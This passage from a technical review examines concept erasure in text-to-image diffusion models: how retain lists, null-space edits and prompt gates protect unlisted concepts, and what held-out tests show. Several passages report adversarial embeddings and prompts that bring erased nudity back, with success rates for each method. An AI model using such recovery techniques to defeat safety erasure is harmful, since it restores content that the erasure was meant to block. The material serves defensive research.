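Filtering out entries reduced the change to the other artists by about a fifth. It also made the erasure stronger, so weaker erasure can't explain the improvement.

But the experiment doesn't show that prior shift is the best way to choose entries, because any shorter list would constrain the edit less. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to test a random list of the same length, or one that ranked artists by how similar their pictures look. They did test much lower and much higher thresholds for the filter. Both led to larger changes in the other artists, so the benefit doesn't come from shortness alone.

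It is also not entirely clear why the variations help. Using more directions for the variations tended to make preservation worse, so SPEED uses only one by default. All the variations then differ from the originals along a single line, and together they add at most one new dimension to the list. Some of the benefit may come from repetition. SPEED treats a direction as free to edit if the listed concepts have only a very small component in it, and near-copies of a concept make its components count for more.

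SPEED can erase 100 celebrities in five seconds, while a single run of adversarial preservation can take most of an hour. But SPEED can only filter candidates that someone has supplied. The list of artistic styles came from the UCE team. For cartoon characters, Li and colleagues took 1,352 names from Wikipedia categories and kept only those whose pages had at least 500,000 views over four years, so less famous characters were excluded before the filter ran.

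When SPEED erased "nudity", its retain list contained only the empty prompt. It therefore did not search for vulnerable concepts, even though losing "person" is a known danger in this case. Li and colleagues also say they have done little testing of abstract concepts such as freedom, combinations such as a blue cat, or cultural concepts such as Día de los Muertos.

### Mining pictures of the target

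ReCARE is designed to find co-occurring concepts, such as the person in a picture of nudity. It starts by generating 500 pictures of the target with the original model, using a prompt such as "A photo of a tench". It then builds its retain list in four steps:

1. For each picture, CLIP ranks every token in its vocabulary by how well it matches, and ReCARE keeps the top 50.
2. ReCARE counts how often each word appears across the 500 pictures and keeps the 100 most frequent.
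3. It sorts these words into six clusters and discards two of them, the cluster closest to the target and the one furthest away.
4. Within the remaining clusters, it removes individual words that are still too close to the target.

For the third step, ReCARE measures distance by removing from each word's embedding $e_t$ the part that lies along the target's embedding $e_c$ and taking the length of what remains:

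$$r(e_t)=\|e_t(I-e_ce_c^T)\|$$

A small $r$ means that the word points almost the same way as the target. The cluster with the smallest average $r$ should contain words such as "naked", which ought to disappear with the target, and the cluster with the largest should contain irrelevant words. In the fourth step, ReCARE leaves out one word at a time. If the centre of the cluster then moves noticeably further from the target, that word was pulling the cluster towards the target, so ReCARE removes it.

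Between 40 and 70 words usually remain, and building the list takes less than two minutes. The paper prints 20 examples for each target, including these:

| Target | Words on the mined list |
|---|---|
| Nudity | person, model, woman, human, figure, mannequin, goddess, posture, girl |
| Van Gogh | stars, moonlight, landscapes, mountains, seascape, art, painting |
| Tench | freshwater, gill, fins, bait, bass, perch, pike, walleye |

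The list for the tench is impressive because it includes several other fish and "freshwater", which lists of similar concepts are likely to miss. But the examples for Van Gogh contain no other artists. Kim and colleagues show pictures in the styles of Picasso, Monet and Matisse that look intact after the erasure, but give no scores for them.

The mined words also depend on what the original model draws. The prompt for nudity was "A photo of a nude person", and the printed examples include "woman", "lady" and "girl" but not "man". If the model mostly drew women, the list may protect men less well, even though erasing "nudity" damages both. The filters can also exclude concepts that some users want to protect. Kim and colleagues remove "body" because it is too close to the target, which is reasonable for preventing leakage, but an anatomy teacher might want to keep it.

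ReCARE uses the listed words as a retain list, training the edited model to behave as before on them. It also uses them to build a replacement for the target, by subtracting the direction that represents the target from the original model's prediction for the listed words. It then trains the edited model to produce the result when asked for the target.

### How well the mined list works

The first three score columns in the table show the share of pictures that passed Kim and colleagues' CLIP test for co-occurring concepts. The last column shows how often an attacker could bring nudity back with an embedding learned from example pictures. AGE is the erasure method from *Fantastic Targets*, and STEREO repeatedly searches for embeddings that bring the target back so that it can erase those too.

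| Method | "Person" after erasing nudity | "Stars" after erasing Van Gogh | "Freshwater" after erasing tench | Nudity recovered by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 57% |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 53% |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – | 62% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 65% |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 27% |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 20% |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 11% |

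ReCARE kept all three concepts at about the original model's level and resisted the attack on nudity best. Some other methods matched the original model on one concept. STEREO came closest to ReCARE in resisting the attack, but it lost "person" almost entirely. MACE kept "person" but lost "stars", so testing a single co-occurring concept isn't enough.

All three tested concepts were on ReCARE's own mined lists. Kim and colleagues also tested ten concepts after erasing nudity, including "mannequin" and "lady", and ReCARE averaged 0.95. Those ten also came from the mined list, as did the moon, mountains and seascape that the team combined with stars in a further test. The scores therefore show that ReCARE protects the words it lists, but they can't show that it finds every co-occurring concept worth protecting or that the ones it misses survive.

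The correlation of 0.905 between these scores and human counts rests on only 15 points, from five models and three concepts. The two differed most clearly for "person" after STEREO, where people could make out figures too degraded for CLIP to recognise.

The team's figures don't support their claim that the erasure methods rank the same when CLIP is replaced with SigLIP, a similar recognition model. For "person", AdvUnlearn has one of the lowest CLIP scores, at 0.36, but the highest SigLIP score, at 0.80. Unless the 0.80 is a misprint, the score depends on the recognition model. This matters more than usual because CLIP also selects the words on the list.

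The two filtering stages mainly prevented leakage. With all 100 mined words on the list, the attack recovered nudity in 27 per cent of pictures, compared with 11 per cent for the filtered list. The score for "person" also rose from 0.88 to 0.94 with filtering, but that difference is small next to other variation in the results. For example, changing the weight of the retain term moved the score between 0.82 and 0.94 without a clear pattern.

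Kim and colleagues also tested other sources for the concepts to keep in STEREO, and used an object detector to count how many pictures generated for "A person" contained a person. The share was 44 per cent with ImageNet classes, 71 per cent with the Oxford words, and 68 per cent with a list from GPT-5, which they had asked for harmless things that often appear with nudity. GPT-5 mostly suggested settings and objects, such as beaches, saunas, sofas and bracelets.

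In a test of two hand-picked words, protecting "person" produced a person in only 64 per cent of pictures, while protecting "figure" produced one in 92 per cent. The best way to protect a concept may therefore be to list a different word, and searching a dictionary or ranking concepts by damage would not identify it.

### What all three searches miss

Each method chooses from a vocabulary or list that someone supplied. For adversarial preservation and ReCARE, the entries are mostly single words, so neither can select "blue chair" for protection, even though erasing "blue couch" can damage it. SPEED can handle phrases and full names, but only if an editor thinks to list them.

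*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) introduces PARSE, a newer method that accepts phrases as targets and compares concepts by their effect on image generation instead of by text similarity. PARSE puts every word in the vocabulary into a prompt such as "a photo of an apple", records how the prompt changes the model's noise prediction compared with an empty prompt, and ranks words by how closely this change matches the target's. CLIP then checks stored pictures of the top words. When the target is "apple", PARSE doesn't erase "fruit", because pictures of fruit don't consistently contain apples.

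However, PARSE uses this ranking to decide what to erase. Its retain list is every other word in the vocabulary, with no estimate of which are vulnerable. The method then takes the directions to be erased and removes anything they share with the retained words. Taken literally, this would leave nothing to erase, because tens of thousands of embeddings almost certainly cover every direction in a space with fewer than 1,000 dimensions. The method therefore needs to represent the retained words with far fewer directions than the definition implies.

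The methods also measure vulnerability in ways that may not match what people see. SPEED measures it once, before the edit, as a change in cross-attention values. Adversarial preservation keeps measuring it as the model changes, but compares noise predictions, which can differ greatly without ruining a picture. ReCARE selects words by how well they fit pictures of the target and doesn't measure damage.

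None of these measures accounts for concepts that the model draws weakly, such as "oboe", which degrade whatever the target is. SPEED would give "oboe" a small prior shift if its embedding had little overlap with the target's, and ReCARE wouldn't find it in pictures of garbage trucks. Adversarial preservation might detect a change in the noise prediction for "oboe", but only if the word were among the 100 closest to the target.

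An editor could avoid these proxies by erasing the target once without protection, comparing pictures from before and after, and listing the concepts that got worse. The obstacle is generating so many pictures. Bui and colleagues used 200 pictures per concept in their study of damage. At that rate, checking the 3,000 Oxford words would take 600,000 pictures from the edited model for every new target, plus 600,000 from the original model that the editor could reuse.

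## What does protecting a listed concept guarantee for an unlisted one?

Any retain list leaves out most concepts. If a method edits only the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ and leaves the key and value of every listed embedding unchanged, then by linearity it also leaves them unchanged for every linear combination of those embeddings. The key and value of any other embedding can change.

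### What a null-space edit keeps fixed

Suppose the edit adds a matrix $\Delta W$ to $W$, and take a mixture $v=a_1c_1+a_2c_2+\dots$ of listed embeddings. Its key or value changes by

$$\Delta W v=a_1\,\Delta W c_1+a_2\,\Delta W c_2+\dots,$$

which is zero if every listed embedding's own change is zero. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, state this as a theorem for their method, Double Projections. Like SPEED, it confines the edit to the null space of the retain list.

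Li and colleagues find the null space by stacking the listed embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C_0$ and applying singular value decomposition to $C_0C_0^T$. The listed embeddings have no component in the directions whose singular value is zero. If these directions form the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P=\hat U\hat U^T$ removes from any vector the part that lies in the span of the listed embeddings. SPEED multiplies its edit by $P$, so the edit has no effect on a listed embedding. With a long list, SPEED must also treat small singular values as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate.

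The span of the listed embeddings is the set of all their linear combinations. If every token in a prompt has an embedding in the span, the edited model generates exactly the same image as before from the same noise. But most of the span is mixtures that no prompt produces. For example, it contains the average of the embeddings for "cat" and "dog", but may not contain "pet". A list of 100 embeddings covers at most 100 of the 768 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings, so a real unlisted concept will almost always lie partly outside the span.

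Listed concepts can also lie partly outside the span. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* explains in its appendix that the text encoder adds a vector for each word's position, after which the tokens influence one another. "Church" therefore has a different embedding in "an image of a church" than in "a wedding outside the old church", and protecting one embedding doesn't fully protect the other. When the team erased one of ten object classes from version 1.4, classifier accuracy on the other nine fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE.

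The loss was only 0.6 points on FLUX, a newer image generator, where the team edited the word embeddings before the encoder adds positions or mixes tokens. Pictures of the other classes still changed slightly, with an average LPIPS of 0.058 (identical pictures would score zero). The edit may also have moved the embeddings of other words in the prompts.

### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues derive the smallest edit that fully redirects one target $t$ to its replacement $t^*$ without moving any listed embedding. It shifts any other concept $u$ by

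$$\Delta W u=\frac{t_\perp\cdot u}{\|t_\perp\|^2}\;W(t^*-t),\qquad t_\perp=Pt,$$

where $t_\perp$ is the part of the target outside the span. If the list contains a single neutral prompt, this is the earlier formula for protecting that prompt, with $\lambda$ set to zero.

The table applies the formula to invented three-dimensional embeddings, each of length 1. The figures are calculations made for this report, not experimental results. They show how far each concept moves as a fraction of the target's change, and a minus sign means the concept moves the opposite way. The "least squares" column uses the UCE formula with $\lambda=0.5$.

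| Concept | Embedding | No list | $r$ listed, least squares | $r$ listed, null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $t$ | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Listed neighbour $r$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Unlisted $u$ | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.768 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Unlisted $x$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Unlisted $y$ | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | −0.42 | −0.75 |

Protecting $r$ helps $u$, which resembles it, but harms $x$, which moves further than the target itself. The edit can no longer use the first coordinate, so it has to act more strongly on the second, where $x$ lies. Loosely speaking, if the target is Snoopy and the listed neighbour is "beagle", the edit can't act on what makes Snoopy a dog, so it has to act more strongly on what makes him a cartoon, which also damages other cartoon characters.

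Protecting $r$ moves $y$, even though $y$ has no overlap with the target and wouldn't have moved without the list. The two coordinates of $y$ had cancelled each other out, and protecting $r$ removed one of them. Such cases may be rare in practice, since CLIP embeddings of different phrases tend to overlap positively.

The least-squares edit has the same but milder side effects. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, its results approach those of the null-space edit if no embedding in the problem is a combination of the others.

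With one listed neighbour and embeddings of length 1, the movement of an unlisted concept depends on just three similarities. Let $a$ be the similarity between the target and the listed neighbour, $s$ the similarity between the target and the unlisted concept, and $b$ the similarity between the listed and unlisted concepts. The unlisted concept then moves by

$$\frac{s-ab}{1-a^2}$$

as a fraction of the target's change, compared with $s$ when there is no list. If all three similarities are positive, protection can help only when $b$ is greater than $as$.

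Suppose the target is a breed of dog and the listed neighbour is another breed with a similarity of 0.9 to it. An unrelated concept with a similarity of 0.5 to both breeds would move 0.26 times as far as the target, compared with 0.5 times if the neighbour were not listed. But a third breed, with a similarity of 0.85 to the target and only 0.7 to the listed breed, would move 1.16 times as far as the target, compared with 0.85 times without the listing. Listing one close neighbour can therefore protect distant concepts while making another close one move further.

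The formula also implies that an unlisted concept $u$ can move by at most $\|u_\perp\|/\|t_\perp\|$ times as much as the target, where $u_\perp$ is the part of $u$ outside the span. A concept that lies almost entirely inside the span is therefore fairly safe, unless the target also lies almost entirely inside it.

### Close neighbours make the edit larger

For the smallest edit that fully redirects the target, the squared size $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ (the sum of the squared entries) equals $\|W(t^*-t)\|^2/\|t_\perp\|^2$. Without a list, the whole of $t$ takes the place of $t_\perp$. Listing one neighbour therefore multiplies the squared size by

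$$\frac{1}{1-\cos^2\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the target and the neighbour.

| Cosine similarity of the listed neighbour to the target | Growth in the edit's squared size |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times |
| 0.99 | 50 times |

"Batman" and "Superman" have a similarity of 0.89, so the growth would be nearly fivefold. If the target lies entirely within the span of the list, no edit can redirect it without moving a listed concept.

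The growth matters because the average squared movement over all directions in the embedding space rises by the same factor. In the worked example, it rises by 56 per cent even though the movement of $r$ falls to zero. SPEED limits the growth by penalising large edits, but the penalty also prevents SPEED from fully redirecting the target.

### What happens to a whole cluster of concepts

Real concepts aren't spread evenly over all directions, so Lee and colleagues, who developed CPE, model them as clusters. They assume that a share $\pi_k$ of the embeddings to be kept lies around a centre $\mu_k$, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread of variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. Their Theorem 2 then gives the expected squared change in the key or value. For a single token embedding $e$, it is

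$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|^2=\Big(\sum_k\pi_k\sigma_k^2\Big)\|\Delta W\|_F^2+\sum_k\pi_k\|\Delta W\mu_k\|^2 .$$

The two terms come from treating $e$ as its cluster's centre plus random noise. The noise contributes the first term, $\sigma_k^2$ times the squared size of the edit, and the centre contributes the second. The product of centre and noise averages to zero. For a whole prompt, the first term must also be multiplied by the number of tokens, a factor that appears in the proof but not in the theorem as stated.

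Listing the centres removes the second term. A null-space edit that preserves several listed breeds also preserves their average, since it is a linear combination of them, so an editor doesn't need a word for the centre. The first term remains and grows with the size of the edit. Lee and colleagues call this a dilemma, because the edit must be large enough to erase the target, but a larger edit increases the expected change to everything else.

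The theorem concerns keys and values, and changing them doesn't necessarily spoil a picture. The team's Theorem 1 shows that a cross-attention layer's output changes by at most a weighted sum of the changes in its keys and values. This is an upper limit, so a high limit allows for damage but doesn't prove that any occurs. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team calculated much larger weights for keys than for values, especially near the middle of the network. That fits SPEED's finding that editing both keys and values did more damage to other concepts than editing the values alone.

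### Do real embeddings fit the theorem?

The theorem assumes that embeddings spread equally in every direction, and this assumption greatly affects how much damage it predicts. Suppose a null-space edit keeps a cluster's centre fixed, the target is a typical member of the cluster, and the members differ from the centre equally in $n$ directions. A typical unlisted member then moves about $1/\sqrt n$ times as far as the target. With all 768 dimensions, that is 3.6 per cent of the target's movement, so the remaining damage is small under the theorem's assumptions.

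If the members differ in only ten directions, the figure is 32 per cent. That assumption seems more realistic for dog breeds, which differ mainly in features such as size, coat and ears. An edit that removes one breed's distinctive features will then affect other breeds that share some of them, so the dilemma is probably worse for close neighbours than the theorem implies, and milder for unrelated concepts.

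Lee and colleagues support the cluster model by citing earlier uses of Gaussian mixtures, including in language identification. Studies of CLIP itself support only part of the cluster model. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) found that text and image embeddings each form a thin shell shaped like a stretched sphere, so they don't spread equally in all directions. This was also true in the 768-dimensional version of CLIP. Even after rescaling to even out the spread, the embeddings' lengths didn't follow the distribution expected of a single Gaussian.

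This rules out a single round cloud of embeddings, but not a mixture of round clusters, because the cluster centres could be arranged unevenly. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) reviews evidence that the density of embeddings varies, with common and rare concepts in different regions, which is compatible with clusters. The theorem needs the spread within each cluster to be equal in all directions, and neither finding shows whether it is. The studies also examine CLIP's single vector for a whole text, whereas cross-attention in Stable Diffusion receives one vector per token.

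The theorem's other main assumption, that the edit is linear, holds exactly for methods such as UCE and SPEED. A method can avoid the dilemma by making its edit nonlinear.

### Replacing the guarantee with a gate

CPE does this with a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and decides how strongly to apply the edit. Ideally, the gate's value $\alpha(E)$ would be 1 when the prompt embeddings $E$ contain the target and 0 otherwise. The change would then be $\alpha(E)\,\Delta W E$, so other concepts wouldn't change however large $\Delta W$ was. Lee and colleagues prove this, though it follows almost directly from the definition. They call finding such a gate "infeasible". One possible reason, under their model, is that Gaussian clusters have no edges, so some embeddings worth keeping will lie arbitrarily close to the target.

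The gate they train instead is

$$f(E)=A\,S(v^TEA),\qquad A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(U_1E)^T(U_2E)}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $U_1$, $U_2$ and $v$ are learned. It works in three steps:

1. The matrix $A$ compares the tokens with one another and forms mixtures of them. This lets the gate take account of whether "Bill" appears with "Clinton" or with "Murray".
2. The function $S$ gives each mixture a score between 0 and 1.
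3. CPE multiplies the edit for each mixture by its score and adds the result to the original key or value.

When a method uses a gate, the retain list supplies example prompts for which the gate should stay closed. An unlisted concept is protected only if the gate stays closed for it too. If the gate opens for a neighbour of the target, the erasure damages that neighbour. The gate can also wrongly stay closed for an unusual description of the target, and the model then generates the target. No theorem limits how often either mistake happens on prompts outside the training examples.

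The team's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show how much the gate depends on those examples. In the test with 50 erased celebrities, training the gate without any listed concepts lowered recognition of the other celebrities from 88.26 to 72.54 per cent. With the list but no gate, recognition of the other celebrities was 83.96 per cent. The erased celebrities were still recognisable in 9.83 per cent of pictures, compared with almost none for the full method.

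These figures partly measure listed concepts. For example, the list for erasing Hugh Jackman included Keanu Reeves, Patrick Stewart and six others from the 100 celebrities in the test. It also included Chris Evans, who was another target, but this causes no conflict because each target has its own gate.

Separate gates create another risk, however, because each added gate could open by mistake. If 100 gates each independently opened wrongly for 1 per cent of harmless prompts, at least one would open for 63 per cent of those prompts. CPE applies only the edit whose gate has the highest score for each token, which prevents several mistaken edits from adding up but still allows a single mistaken edit.

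A gate can also be too narrow. Lee and colleagues tried to bring nudity back with prompts designed to defeat the erasure. The prompts succeeded 82 per cent of the time against a gate trained in the ordinary way, and 30 per cent of the time against one also trained on embeddings that recovered the erased concept. In a separate test on celebrities, this extra training barely affected how well the model preserved the other celebrities.

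Other methods have to make the same decision about where to draw the line:

- **Similarity to the target.** *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) applies its edit to tokens whose similarity to the target exceeds a threshold. A low threshold erases more thoroughly but can also suppress concepts close to the target. In FLUX, prompts for Snoopy generally scored higher than prompts for Mickey, but the gap varied between layers, so the method sets a separate threshold for each layer.
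- **Features inside the image generator.** *DSS* (2026) reports that gates based on text embeddings can open because of a sensitive word even when the picture doesn't contain the target. A request for nude-coloured lipstick is the kind of prompt that could cause this. Features from the middle of the network matched the contents of the picture better.
- **Comparison with chance.** *GRACE* (2026) measures how much of a feature vector lies in the directions most sensitive to the target. Its threshold is the amount expected for a random vector, plus a margin. This is a sensible way to spare unrelated concepts, but a close neighbour is far from random and may well exceed it.

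### Fine-tuning has no such guarantee

Fine-tuning methods such as ESD train on the network's output, which isn't a linear function of the weights or the text embeddings. Even if the edited model matched the original perfectly on "cat" and "dog", the two could still differ on the average of those embeddings. The retain term doesn't guarantee a perfect match on listed concepts either, because it only penalises differences on the noisy latents seen during training.

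A weaker version of the linear argument still applies when the weights change very little. The change in the noise prediction for a concept $c$ is then approximately

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_\theta(c)\approx J(c)\,(\theta'-\theta),$$

where $J(c)$ describes how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. If the right-hand side is zero for every listed concept, it is also zero for any concept whose $J(c)$ is a linear combination of theirs. Protection therefore extends to concepts that depend on the weights in the same way, and these needn't be the ones with similar text embeddings. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further, and thorough erasure may need to move them a long way.

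Some researchers in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones, impose a similar constraint during training. They project each update onto the null space of features from previous tasks, as Li and colleagues describe. An erasure method could do the same with features from listed concepts, but the constraint would again cover only the features recorded.

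Changing more of the network also gives an edit more ways to affect distant concepts. An edit to $W_k$ and $W_v$ affects a picture only through the text of its prompt, but the other layers process every picture, whatever the prompt. Lee and colleagues compared ESD restricted to cross-attention with a version that they describe as tuning all the weights. After each version had erased 100 artistic styles, the classifier recognised celebrities in 81 per cent of the pictures from the restricted version and 29 per cent of those from the other.

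Full tuning did better instead when 50 celebrities were erased and 100 others were tested. It kept 28 per cent of pictures of the others recognisable, compared with only 10 per cent for the version restricted to cross-attention, though the restricted version also erased its targets more thoroughly. Neither version had a retain list. Restricting an edit to cross-attention may therefore protect distant concepts more than close neighbours.

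## What do tests on unlisted concepts show?

The theory gives almost no guarantee for unlisted concepts, so only experiments can show whether erasure damages them. A held-out test measures damage to concepts that weren't on the retain list during erasure. Such tests are rarer than they seem, because several well-known preservation scores come from concepts that were on the list. The experiments below used Stable Diffusion 1.4 unless otherwise noted.

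### Five listed classes and 95 unlisted ones

The broadest test on unlisted concepts is in the supplement to *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*. The paper's method, FADE, protects the five classes whose pictures most resemble those of the class being erased. After erasing a dog breed, a flower or a bird, the team tested those five classes and the next 95 most similar. Accuracy stayed above 75 per cent on both groups in all three datasets. The team measured accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier that it had fine-tuned on 1,000 generated pictures of each class.

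FADE therefore doesn't preserve the five listed classes while damaging all the others. But the unlisted classes are all less similar to the target than the listed ones. For the nine targets in the supplement, the nearest listed class is 92.7 to 98.7 per cent similar to the target, and no unlisted class exceeds 93.1 per cent. The flower collection has only 102 classes, so the 95 unlisted ones make up nearly all of it, regardless of how little they resemble the target.

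Distance alone makes a large difference, even for methods that don't list any neighbours. The table shows the percentage of pictures the classifier recognised, averaged over the nine targets from the supplement's figures.

| Method | Neighbours listed? | Nearest class | Fifth-nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | no | 2 | 42 |
| Concept Ablation | no | 56 | 80 |
| SPM | no | 65 | 88 |
| FADE | yes | 91 | 95 |

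With ESD, accuracy rises from 2 to 42 per cent within the first five classes. Accuracy on the other 95 would probably be higher still, even though ESD uses no list. The supplement doesn't test the rival methods on those 95 classes or FADE without its list, so we can't tell how much of FADE's result comes from the list. The 75 per cent mark is also lenient. The original model scored above 90 per cent on most of the listed classes, so a class could lose 15 points and still pass.

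The most informative comparison is between the fifth class, which is listed, and the sixth, which isn't. For seven of the nine targets, these two classes' similarities to the target differ by less than one percentage point. When the target is the barn swallow, for example, the listed cerulean warbler scores 91.65 and the unlisted blue grosbeak 91.58. According to the supplement, accuracy improves consistently from the first class to the tenth, whereas it should drop at the sixth if a list protected only the names on it.

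That suggests some protection spreads to unlisted classes, but the evidence is weak. The reported scores for the listed classes don't rise steadily for every target. After the team erased the blanket flower, the nearest class scored 99 per cent and the fifth only 83, so a modest drop at the sixth could be hard to detect. The comparison also covers only moderately close classes, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the list had omitted the Brittany spaniel, which has a similarity of 98.2 per cent to the Welsh springer.

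### Erasing celebrities and testing others

Many papers use a test from *MACE* with 200 celebrities. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face recogniser, reliably identifies these celebrities in the original model's pictures. Researchers erase 10, 50 or 100 of them and check whether the model can still draw another 100. They use five prompts per person, for a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photo and a picture at a public event.

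Li and colleagues ran this test on SPEED and four other methods, generating one picture per prompt for each of the 100 people to keep. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the detector recognised the right person.

| Method | Others, after 10 erased | Others, after 50 erased | Others, after 100 erased | The 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
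| Concept Ablation | 77.9 | 75.4 | 58.8 | 42.9 |
| UCE | 71.2 | 31.9 | 20.9 | 0.0 |
| RECE | 67.4 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 2.4 |
| MACE | 87.7 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 4.8 |
| SPEED | 89.1 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 5.9 |

SPEED did best at every number of erasures tested. Its lead over MACE after ten erasures is too small to mean much, because with 500 pictures each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The five-point lead after 100 erasures is more convincing.

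However, according to the appendix, every run included all 100 people to keep in the "retain set", the paper's term for the concepts that SPEED protects. The 85.5 per cent therefore measures how well SPEED protects listed celebrities and isn't evidence about unlisted ones.

SPEED's filter probably removed some of the 100 names from the final list. Separate scores for those names would have given a partial held-out test, though an easy one, because the filter discards the names least at risk. The paper reports only the average for all 100.

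An average can also hide serious damage to individuals. If one of the 100 people became completely unrecognisable, the score would fall by only about 0.9 points. SPEED's fall of about four points after 100 erasures could mean that everyone became slightly harder to recognise, or that four or five people became completely unrecognisable. Five pictures per person are too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

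### Which of the tested names were on the list?

Lee and colleagues ran similar tests on their own method, CPE, and on several others. They erased 50 celebrities or 100 artistic styles and tested 100 other names of the same kind. Their appendix describes each method's retain list, so readers can check it for overlap with the tested names. The table also includes SPEED's celebrity test.

| Test | Retain list | Were the tested names on it? |
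|---|---|---|
| SPEED, celebrities | the 100 tested celebrities, then filtered | yes, apart from any the filter removed |
| MACE, celebrities | 100 celebrities and all COCO captions | yes |
| UCE, celebrities | 100 celebrities | probably |
| CPE, celebrities | for each target, 50 similar names from a pool of 500, plus 100 phrases | some |
| MACE, artists | 100 styles and all COCO captions | probably |
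| UCE, artists | 1,734 styles | at least two, probably many more |
| CPE, artists | for each target, 50 similar names from the same 1,734, plus 100 phrases | some |

Lee and colleagues state that MACE's list of protected concepts consisted of the remaining celebrities and the COCO captions. MACE's score of 84.6 per cent on those celebrities and its good results on the captions therefore measure how well it protects listed concepts. For UCE, the appendix gives only the number of celebrities on the list. These were probably the celebrities tested. If so, being listed didn't help them much, because only 34 per cent of their pictures remained recognisable.

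CPE's scores are harder to classify because each target has its own list. The list for Hugh Jackman includes eight of the 100 tested celebrities, and the list for Claude Monet includes two of the 100 tested artists, Albert Bierstadt and Albert Marquet. Most of the tested names were therefore unlisted for any one target. But CPE lists the names most similar to each target, so the tested people who most resemble a target, for whom being left off the list would matter most, are also the most likely to be on it.

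The Monet list also includes five of the 100 artists targeted for erasure, among them Camille Pissarro and Camille Corot. CPE avoids a conflict because it uses separate gates, but a method with one list for all targets would have to both erase and protect these artists.

Similar overlaps affect other results. SPEED's test on Van Gogh measured changes to Gauguin's style, one of the 1,734 from which SPEED drew its list. FADE's comparison with rival methods and ReCARE's scores for co-occurring concepts also rely on listed names.

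When Gandikota and colleagues introduced UCE, they erased some artists, listed others to protect, and left a third group out of both sets. They report that listing artists substantially reduced interference with the third group. This supports the idea that protection spreads to unlisted artists, but the main text gives no separate score for that group.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the team took 1,000 artists, erased some and put all the rest on the list of concepts to protect. They then measured CLIP scores on COCO captions, which weren't on the list. The original model scored 31.32. The score was 31.22 after 50 erasures and 30.08 after 100, but it fell to 21.06 after 500. The list had shrunk to 500 names by then, so the experiment can't separate the effect of erasing more artists from that of a shorter list.

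Lee and colleagues got a much worse result with UCE. After they erased 100 styles with 1,734 on the protected list, the CLIP score on COCO captions was 19.17. The difference is too large to be chance and probably comes from different settings, so any single team's results for UCE on unlisted prompts should be treated with caution.

### Protecting artists and testing celebrities

Lee and colleagues also tested artistic styles and cartoon characters after erasing celebrities, and celebrities and characters after erasing styles. The lists used when erasing one kind of concept weren't designed to cover the other kinds, so these are close to true held-out tests. The table shows CLIP scores for styles and characters, and the percentage of pictures in which the detector recognised the celebrity.

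| Method | Styles, after erasing 50 celebrities | Characters, after erasing 50 celebrities | Celebrities recognised, after erasing 100 styles | Characters, after erasing 100 styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.96 | 29.14 | 90.9 | 29.14 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 26.65 | 25.82 | 81.4 | 25.20 |
| UCE | 20.41 | 19.53 | 3.7 | 19.71 |
| MACE | 27.25 | 27.47 | 10.8 | 24.56 |
| CPE | 29.01 | 29.27 | 89.8 | 29.14 |

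The most striking result is for MACE. When it erased 50 celebrities and its list of protected concepts included the 100 celebrities used for testing, the detector recognised those 100 in 84.6 per cent of pictures. When it erased 100 artistic styles and the list held artists and captions instead, the detector recognised the same 100 people in 10.8 per cent, although one would expect erasing artistic styles to harm celebrities less than erasing other celebrities does.

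The larger number of targets doesn't seem to explain this, because Li and colleagues found that MACE kept 80.2 per cent of pictures recognisable after erasing 100 celebrities. The wording of the test prompts might explain part of it, since three of the five ask for a portrait, a sketch or an oil painting, and erasing artists might spoil those in particular. But if only those three had failed completely, the other two would still have left about 36 per cent of all pictures recognisable.

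The missing names are therefore a likely cause of much of the damage. They can't be the only cause, since ESD had no list and kept the celebrities recognisable in 81.4 per cent of pictures. MACE also changes the model differently from ESD, and its settings vary between tasks. The result does show that a model can score well on listed names and still be severely damaged elsewhere, even when thousands of everyday captions are also listed.

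CPE avoided this damage. After erasing 100 styles, it kept celebrities recognisable in 89.8 per cent of pictures, close to the original model's 90.9, although celebrities were not on its retain list. Lee and colleagues also removed parts of CPE in the test with 50 erased celebrities, and the results show that its gate protected unlisted styles more than its retain list did. The CLIP score for styles was 28.96 for the original model, 29.01 for the full CPE, 28.12 without the retain list, and 25.64 with the list but no gate.

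Removing the gate harmed styles more than removing the list did, but removing the list was more harmful for other celebrities. This makes sense if the gate closes easily for prompts that are very different from the target but must be trained on examples of similar people to close for them. The list also helped the unlisted styles slightly, presumably by training the gate to close more reliably.

The scores for characters deserve less weight. Lee and colleagues gathered the 64 names by searching for words that a language tool places near famous characters such as Pikachu. The list includes "dumbo", "elmo" and "naruto", but also "magnifique", "butstill" and "lowkey". A change in the average score may therefore be a poor measure of whether the model can still draw real characters.

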